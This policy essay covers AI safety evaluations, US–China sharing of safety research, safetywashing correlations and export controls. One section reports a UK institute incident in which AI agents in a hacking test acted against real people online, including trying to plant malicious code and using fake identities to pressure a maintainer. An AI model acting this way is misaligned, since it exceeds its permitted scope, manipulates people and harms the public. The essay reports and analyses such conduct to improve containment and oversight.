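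Researchers consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because an attacker cannot simply reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Methods that make a trained model "forget" are weaker, and retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of them. Filtering has limits too, since a user can still give the model a dangerous document to work from.

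Tse and colleagues do not report whether Z.AI filters its own data this way, but they describe how it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave wider access through its own servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is better evidence of use than an endorsement. However, the account relies on the company's own statement, and the release came three months before the framework, so the framework may describe what Z.AI was already doing.

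One recommendation fits poorly with the rest of the framework. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and allows lighter checks for open models well below them. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much danger a release adds to what people can already get. But a closed model's developer can block an attacker, and nobody can do that for an open model, so an open model that trails the best closed ones can still be the most dangerous one that a criminal can run without supervision. The framework acknowledges that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

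### What the Shanghai tests found

The July 2025 report covered 18 models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba and Western ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and a few reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

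In the hacking test, each model received a computer with security tools and tried to find a hidden piece of text, or "flag", by breaking into a practice system. Each model tried each of CyBench's 40 challenges once. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest success rate, 25 per cent, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models on 22.5 per cent each. The difference is ten successes against nine, so the ranking means little. It is more notable that a Chinese state-backed laboratory named a Chinese model as the highest scorer on a test of dangerous abilities.

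The low scores may partly reflect the set-up. The laboratory stopped each attempt after 30 messages, and many attempts failed because the model ran out of messages. In the next version, the laboratory allowed 80 or 150 steps, depending on the task, and gave each model five attempts. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a single attempt has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five.

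*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the tests that used the laboratory's own PACEbench. PACEbench has 32 practice environments of four types: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, five where the attacker has to break into one machine to reach the next, and three behind modern firewalls. Many networks of the second type include machines with no known flaw, because a real attacker doesn't know in advance which targets are vulnerable. The overall score weights the four types at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

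| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chained machines | Firewalls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
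| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

The text and table in Liu and colleagues' paper disagree in two places. They write that no model got past any of the firewalls, but the table gives three models a score of one third for that task. If the text is right, Claude's overall score drops to about 0.27, which is still the highest. They also describe every challenge as a pass or a fail, but the table includes a score of 0.067 for a set of five, where a single pass would give 0.2. The table may therefore include partial credit. An outside laboratory would need the raw results to resolve these discrepancies.

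In the tests, models did much worse when they had to find the vulnerable machine themselves, and none completed the longest chain of attacks. The report also covers defences, including one in which an attacking agent breaks into a system and reports how, and a defending agent repairs the flaw and checks that the service still works.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have published fewer formal safety policies than their American competitors. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, named frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A framework does not guarantee safety, though. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade, along with DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

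DeepSeek published some safety information in a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. Tse and colleagues cite the paper as an example of good documentation. They also cite it when they warn that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to an attacker. According to China Daily, 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. Z.AI has now co-written a framework, but the framework advises developers in general and does not bind the company's next release.

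Chinese institutes also test domestic models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It classed one as "controllable", three as low risk and nine as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a translation and commentary, notes that CAICT found high risks in its tests but anonymised most of the results. A foreign scientist can learn from these results that a problem exists but can't check it on the model concerned.

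Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring service. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026 it launched a second version of the service and announced that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another framework for testing frontier risks, developed mainly at institutes in Beijing.

### What British and American testers found

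Open weights let foreign governments test Chinese models without asking anyone in China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done so repeatedly. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). According to NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, CAISI also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released that June.

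In July the American centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the strongest models gained it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

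The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

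Five months earlier, no model in the Shanghai tests had completed the longest attack chain. The results suggest that a finding of this kind can soon go out of date, but they do not measure progress directly because the networks were different.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the test did not compare the two countries' safeguards. The result still matters for Moonshot's users, and the company can read the findings without having agreed to any exchange.

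### Publication or contact

Software is the clearest example of a Western method used in Chinese laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab ran its 2025 hacking test on Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, and published the settings. The CyBench hacking tasks were also public. Because Inspect and CyBench package the test with its scoring, they come close to the "turnkey" equipment that Collins described.

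Inspect's users still have to choose how long a model may work and how many attempts it gets, and the laboratory changed both settings within seven months. Experienced testers could have discussed those choices in an afternoon, but the published reports do not show whether anyone outside the laboratory advised on them.

The evidence of contact is better for 2026. In May, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, who head the two organisations behind the Shanghai framework, were on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists them beside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American developers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) alongside people from Western organisations that evaluate AI.

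Ng and Stephen Casper, an American researcher and a lead writer of the Singapore document, commented on a draft of the open-weight framework. Concordia AI also held workshops on the subject in Paris and, with the American non-profit FAR.AI, in Shanghai. Casper had co-written several of the papers that the framework cites, including one on filtering training data and one on testing models by tampering with them. The acknowledgements mention the reviewers and participants but not what any of them changed.

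Even here, most of the content probably came from published work. The section on reducing risk cites one 2025 article by the British institute eight times, and the options for staged release come from Western papers published in 2023. Contact may have helped the Chinese authors choose between published methods or spot weaknesses in them. Comparing drafts from before and after the reviewers commented would show how much it helped. The documents do not show that contact was necessary for the 2025 tests, although Chinese researchers had attended the first Singapore meeting three months before the report came out.

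Concordia AI is an unusual intermediary because its staff help write international reports and also write frameworks with a state-backed laboratory and a leading developer. The Kurchatov Institute played a somewhat similar role for the Russian navy, but it worked on secret sites, while most of what Concordia AI passes on is public.

### Methods from China

Shanghai AI Lab has released its own evaluation software, which includes more than 25 sets of test data and a tool for diagnosing why a model fails. Western laboratories can download it as easily as Shanghai AI Lab downloaded Inspect. A Tsinghua University web page lists the 2025 test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any of them.

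The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and a simulated network rather than PACEbench. Western testers could still learn from the Chinese work. Some tests let a model assume that every target is vulnerable. PACEbench addresses this weakness by including machines with no known flaw, and anyone could copy the idea from the paper.

In March 2026 Zhou became chair of a new Chinese expert group whose vice-chairs came from government bodies, including a police research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that at the group's first meeting he proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. That would require much closer contact than exchanging software. A government that accepts a foreign test needs to know that the tester made a proper effort to draw out the model's abilities,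 much as American seismologists needed to know what rock lay under the Soviet test site.

### What the British incident teaches about isolating tests

An evaluator also has to keep a dangerous test from affecting anyone outside it. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the British institute failed to do this in July 2026 and disclosed the failure within about ten days. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

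Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Evaluators may therefore have to isolate runs from each other as well as from the public.

The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the agents' full abilities. Some tasks were wrongly configured, which led an agent to treat going beyond the exercise as the only way to succeed. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

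UK AISI drew three lessons:

- Evaluators should justify internet access for each test and restrict it to what the test needs.
- They should monitor agents during the run, with a system that can block actions outside the test.
- They should assume that a capable agent may go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a permitted solution.

The institute had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people or using the open internet to complete the task, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It concluded that good containment should not depend on whether a model complies with its limits. By that standard, instructions would not be enough without a restricted connection.

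Other Western evaluators had made similar mistakes. Anthropic (2026) searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have had internet access and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth case, from January 2026, was in records the search had missed.

Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 hacking test had the same main weakness. It gave agents unrestricted internet access and let them install any software. The laboratory ran some of its other attack tests on a public online practice platform. Liu and colleagues report that they ran the 2026 version in isolated containers on local machines, months before the British incident. This was a sensible change, although a container isolated from its host computer can still be connected to the internet.

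Their instructions to the agent are more worrying in light of what happened in Britain. They told the agent always to propose a next step and called passivity "a failure state", but they also told it not to run dangerous commands. A persistent agent gives a better measure of what a model can do, but persistence on a very hard task was part of the problem in Britain.

It is unclear whether any Chinese rule requires the precautions that the British institute has now adopted. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise trials of new products. These sandboxes are different from the closed computing environments that testers use. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026)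 describes the committee's plans for further standards, including one on testing agents. The plans mention limits on an agent's scope and autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but mainly concern agents in everyday use.

The British lessons are public, and a Chinese laboratory could act on the first by changing its network settings. Monitoring an agent during a run is harder, because somebody has to decide which actions are suspicious and keep false alarms manageable. If the British institute built this monitoring into Inspect, Chinese users could get much of it by downloading an update.

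## Which AI safety research gives capabilities away

British testing software helped a Chinese laboratory measure how well AI models can hack. A developer could use the same measurements to train a model to hack better. Before sharing safety research with a rival, a government therefore needs a way to tell which parts of it also make AI systems more capable.

General guidance for academics who work with partners in rival countries usually tells them to look into a partner's military links, check sanctions lists and consult the US export control list. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks take account of how a particular technology works. They propose a more specific method for AI safety, which sorts research by what a rival could gain from it.

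### Four risks and four research areas

The first two risks in their proposal concern AI capabilities, and the other two arise from the cooperation itself:

- The research could advance the most capable AI systems in the world, whoever builds them.
- It could help the rival more than the donor and so narrow the donor's lead.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
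- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The first two risks can occur separately. If both sides discover a method together, they advance the frontier but the gap between them stays the same. The leader can also narrow the gap without advancing the frontier, by handing over a method it has been using in secret.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks:

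| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

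Verification mechanisms check an existing claim about an AI system. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier would start with the model and a dataset and check the developer's claim to have used it. Other mechanisms could confirm how much computing power went into a training run. The two sides can agree beforehand what each will learn, as with nuclear information barriers, so the check need not reveal anything that makes a model better.

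Verification carries some risk. Researchers who build a checking device into AI chips may need to know secret details of the chips, and an inspector in a data centre may learn how its guards and alarms work. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into the mechanism and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. A bigger limitation is that much of the technology does not exist yet. Bucknall and colleagues describe mathematical methods for proving that an AI system meets a specification as severely underdeveloped for language models, and they say work on verifying the use of computing power is at an early stage.

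Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting a model's weights. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all the parties already know, which also limits their value for passing on safety techniques. A protocol can still get a laboratory to apply what it knows, as a written rule against pipetting by mouth did in biology.

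The main danger with protocols is political. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted internationally and Chinese authorities then enforced on foreign companies in China. They consider this an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

Infrastructure includes both computers that several countries share and software for running tests. The ratings are higher because a shared computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as safe ones, but Bucknall and colleagues think general testing software such as Inspect probably exposes no secrets.

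The ratings are the judgements of more than 20 people, none of whom listed a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese official might worry more about verification, which could bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and they warn against reading the table as a reason to avoid the riskier ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on their work but includes some risk evaluations among the subjects rivals could usefully share.

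*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground between the two countries. Common ground on a topic doesn't always make it safe to share research on it. Both governments worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, but the details of how to test for them are among the riskiest to share.

### RAND's narrower list

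RAND is more cautious. It thinks the safer choice for the United States may be to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management protocols, incident reporting, red lines and the practical lessons of running an AI safety institute.

RAND and Bucknall's group agree about protocols but differ on verification, which is technical work that Bucknall's group considers fairly safe. The two groups overlap, since two RAND researchers helped write the Bucknall proposal. RAND's rule is easier for an official to apply, because deciding whether a meeting is technical takes less expertise than rating it for four risks. But the rule would also exclude harmless technical work, such as a public method for checking how much computing power a developer has used.

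RAND sees a benefit for the United States too. In January 2025, when RAND was writing, all three Chinese regulations on AI systems in force required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that Americans lacked.

Policy discussions can also reveal technical facts. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers of unofficial talks. The first is proliferation, or spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second is unintentionally disclosing capabilities. For example, if a company scientist explains at a private meeting why her employer has just tightened its rules on cyberattacks, her listeners may guess what an unreleased model can do, even though she hasn't told them how to build one.

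### Learning from human feedback

The standard example of a safety technique that also increases capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works as follows:

1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one.
2. After many such choices, a second model learns to give each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts what people will prefer.
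3. The developer trains the first model to write answers that earn high rewards.

A common formula for the second step is:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. It doesn't specify what people ought to prefer. The same method can therefore teach a model to refuse to help with a bomb, or make it a more useful product by rewarding it for following instructions well. RAND adds that a developer could use it to teach either American values or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

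Sharing this safety technique could clearly pass on capabilities, but most of that has already happened. Researchers have published papers on the method since 2017, and a group at Peking University wrote the paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite for the method's effect on performance. An American who explained the basic method to a Chinese developer today would give away almost nothing. The details of how a leading company applies it could still be valuable, including how the company instructs the people who compare answers and how it stops the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward. Those details resemble the tacit knowledge that Collins studied.

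### Tests for biological and cyber danger

Scientists can share some parts of a test for dangerous AI abilities without sharing the others. The questions may be sensitive because a biologist who writes a realistic test of weapons knowledge has to decide which steps are hard and what counts as a correct answer. A list of such questions with answers could guide a weapons programme. Public tests reduce this risk by asking about related knowledge instead.

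Testers' methods for getting the best performance out of a model can also leak. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some products. Testers need such methods to measure a model's full abilities, but they also make the model more capable for every user.

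A developer who wants a model that can break into computers can train many versions and use a test's scoring system to keep whichever scores highest. Hacking tests suit this purpose particularly well because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. A biological test is harder to use this way if an expert has to mark the answers.

One possible compromise is to run the test in a sealed computing environment, where the developer would not see the questions and the tester would not get a copy of the model. Bucknall and colleagues report that early demonstrations suggest such environments can protect test data. But the developer would still learn its model's score, and if it could repeat the test often enough, it could train the model to score higher without seeing the questions. The two sides would therefore need to limit the number of attempts in advance, just as nuclear inspectors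 have to set limits before measuring a warhead.

### Interpretability and incident reports

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, for example to find out whether it is hiding something. RAND warns that interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs for AI systems. Greater efficiency would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have had limited access to advanced chips.

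The warning is plausible but hard to turn into a rule. A discovery about how models store facts might lead to a better design years later, or never, and neither the discoverer nor a security officer can know in advance. Withholding all such work would also deprive a rival of one of the few ways to look for hidden dangers in its own models. The Bucknall proposal covers only four areas, and interpretability is not one of them.

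A topic can be safe to share in general but sensitive in a particular case, as incident reports are. Two governments can agree on a blank form, with boxes for what happened, how serious it was and who must be told, without revealing anything about their models. But a completed form could reveal what an unreleased model can do and which software flaw it exploited.

The proposed American and Chinese notification system would have to address this problem. Bucknall and colleagues say that any standard should specify what information to share, with whom, and for which kinds of incident. One country could at first warn the other only that an incident might affect it, and technical staff could provide more detail once both sides had fixed the flaw. The other country might need the detail sooner if it used the same software.

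### Comparing safety scores with general ability

The arguments about all these techniques rely heavily on plausible stories. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such stories with measurements. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety tests allow it, they compared scores across dozens of models:

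1. They collected each model's results on a set of general tests, including mathematics, reasoning and medical questions.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and combined them into one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most. For chat models, it captured about 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

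The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. When no two models tie, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models take three tests. The first is a general test, the second measures whether they repeat common misconceptions, and the third measures whether they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Higher scores are better, and rank 1 goes to the lowest score.

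| Model | General score (rank) | Misconceptions score (rank) | Jailbreak score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (1) | 40 (1) | 70 (4) |
| B | 35 (2) | 55 (3) | 60 (2) |
| C | 50 (3) | 50 (2) | 75 (5) |
| D | 70 (4) | 80 (4) | 50 (1) |
| E | 90 (5) | 85 (5) | 65 (3) |

For misconceptions, only B and C change places. The squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 120 = 0.9. This safety test ranks the models almost exactly as the general test does. For jailbreaks, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 26 ÷ 120 = −0.3.

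Five models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Shuffling the five jailbreak ranks at random would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.3 about 68 per cent of the time, and one at least as far from zero as 0.9 only about 8 per cent of the time.

Ren and colleagues found that, among real models, scores on some safety tests rise with general capability and scores on others fall. The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions, and 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge. It was 0.79 and 0.62 for two measures of how much people like a model's answers, which is what RLHF aims to improve. It was −0.31 for resistance to jailbreaks written by people and −0.67 for the tendency not to flatter users. Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability.

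How strongly a safety property correlates with capabilities can depend on how it is measured. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in chat models because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolated errors in confidence had a correlation of only 0.20.

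### What the correlation shows about leakage

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities, a technique that raises those scores may also make models more capable. If a donor's only evidence for a new safety technique is a better score on TruthfulQA, for example, the technique may simply make models more accurate, and a rival would gain from that too. The donor should then look for evidence that the technique does more than improve accuracy.

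But the method shows only whether more capable models also get better safety scores. A government worried about leakage would want to know whether a particular safety technique would make a rival's model more capable. To find out, researchers could apply the technique to one copy of a model, give another copy a similar amount of ordinary training, and compare their general abilities. Even this experiment would not show whether the technique offered an insight that led to a better design years later.

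Tests of weapons knowledge show that a test can be hard to use for safetywashing and still be sensitive to share. Ren and colleagues scored these tests so that a model did better by knowing less about weapons. More capable models knew more and so scored lower, with correlations between capability and score of −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. The researchers concluded that developers could not easily use such tests for safetywashing, since a more powerful model would look worse. But a rival could use the same tests to check whether its model was becoming more dangerous, so they are among the more sensitive tests to share.

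Sharing a safety benchmark isn't necessarily harmful just because scores on it correlate highly with general ability. Scores on a list of questions about common misconceptions may correlate this way, but reading the list would teach a competent developer almost nothing.

### Later results

Newer studies have mostly tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and their results are less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. Across the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with a general knowledge test, but across 20 models the correlation fell to 0.16. Two of the safety tests also seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of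 −0.64, but this pattern disappeared across 18 models.

They found a simpler fault in R-Judge's main score. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 real models. A laboratory that adopted this test from abroad could therefore choose a worse model and believe it was safer.

A weak model can also look safe because it fails to do anything. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, tested phone-operating agents at 700 moments when the next tap could do harm, such as by paying for a subscription without asking the user. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in only 9.5 per cent of cases, but it did nothing useful in 71.5 per cent.

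Across the eight agents, general ability had an ordinary correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but a correlation of only 0.24 with choosing the safe action when an agent did act. The sample is small, but the distinction is important for leakage. Helping an agent read a screen better would turn some harmless failures into actions, both safe and unsafe, while helping it choose better at risky moments should add much less to what it can do.

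Newer models are not reliably safer than older ones. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new versions in nine model families on 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, with Grok's rising by 22.8 percentage points. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several other tests, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. A government therefore can't count on a rival's models becoming safe as they improve, which strengthens the case for sharing techniques that target safety specifically.

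### What American law allows

American export rules depend more on whether research is public than on whether it concerns safety. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods, and telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. With a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, the rules don't cover information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.

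An American scientist can therefore publish a method for detecting deception in AI models, and a Chinese laboratory can read it. She can also present it at a conference open to the public. If a company keeps the method secret, the company may need a licence to explain it privately to the same laboratory, depending on the technology, the recipient and the intended use. The exemption for published research can produce odd results, because it covers a published method that also improves capability but not a secret one that only improves safety.

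Rules about AI models have changed quickly. The Shenzhen WTO Affairs Centre's trade bulletin of 22 June 2026 listed an American order barring foreign parties from using two AI models. Its bulletin of 6 July reported that the Commerce Department had withdrawn an export control order on Anthropic's core models. A joint test that needed access to an American model could have become illegal and then legal again while scientists were still planning it.

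Restrictions on partners may matter more to academics than restrictions on technology. In August the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their work with institutions on its Section 1286 list, according to the Shenzhen centre's bulletin of 24 August. The list covers foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers a risk to American research. The National Science Foundation's ban on projects with restricted Chinese institutions also applies to AI research. Academics can still legally read Chinese papers under these measures, but universities have a reason to avoid joint work even on harmless subjects. In October, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported a Chinese protest against American measures aimed at companies.

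### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. They would add 14 technologies to the list of prohibited exports and 26 to the list of restricted exports, which need a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40 technologies, 23 are in AI.

According to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*, the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least two trillion parameters (weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. For AI agents, one condition is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with minimum standards of speed and consistency.

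Xinhua published the commerce ministry's account of how the rules would apply, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms how they would treat overseas deployment and remote access.

| What a Chinese organisation wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or a paper | Outside the controls |
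| Release restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Do joint research using foreign resources, or help to write international standards | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence needed |
| Install it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
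| Export technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI | Prohibited |

Rong applies the rules to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. The open-source versions of the first two would be exempt from the controls, but ERNIE 5.0 would not, because Baidu has kept it closed. DeepSeek V4 Pro is below the parameter threshold but ranks among the top ten, and it too would be exempt because its weights are public.

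The exemptions for open-source releases and papers would cover most of what Chinese and Western safety researchers have exchanged so far. Shanghai AI Laboratory's published hacking tests would remain available, for example. An unpublished hacking evaluation could be restricted, because a realistic one may rely on AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws, which are on the restricted list. The draft's automatic licences for joint research might make such an evaluation easy to share, but a laboratory would first have to decide whether it was restricted or prohibited.

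China's commerce ministry says the controls do not target any country and that it wants dialogue on the spread of AI technology and the loss of human control over it. The draft is not final, but a temporary registration rule took effect the day the draft appeared. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports that exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. They must register before transferring ownership abroad, licensing technology for foreign use or passing control of its owner to a foreign party, and the ministry can add to this list. Ordinary conversation between scientists is not on the list, but a laboratory that wants to let a foreign partner use an unpublished testing tool may have to register first.
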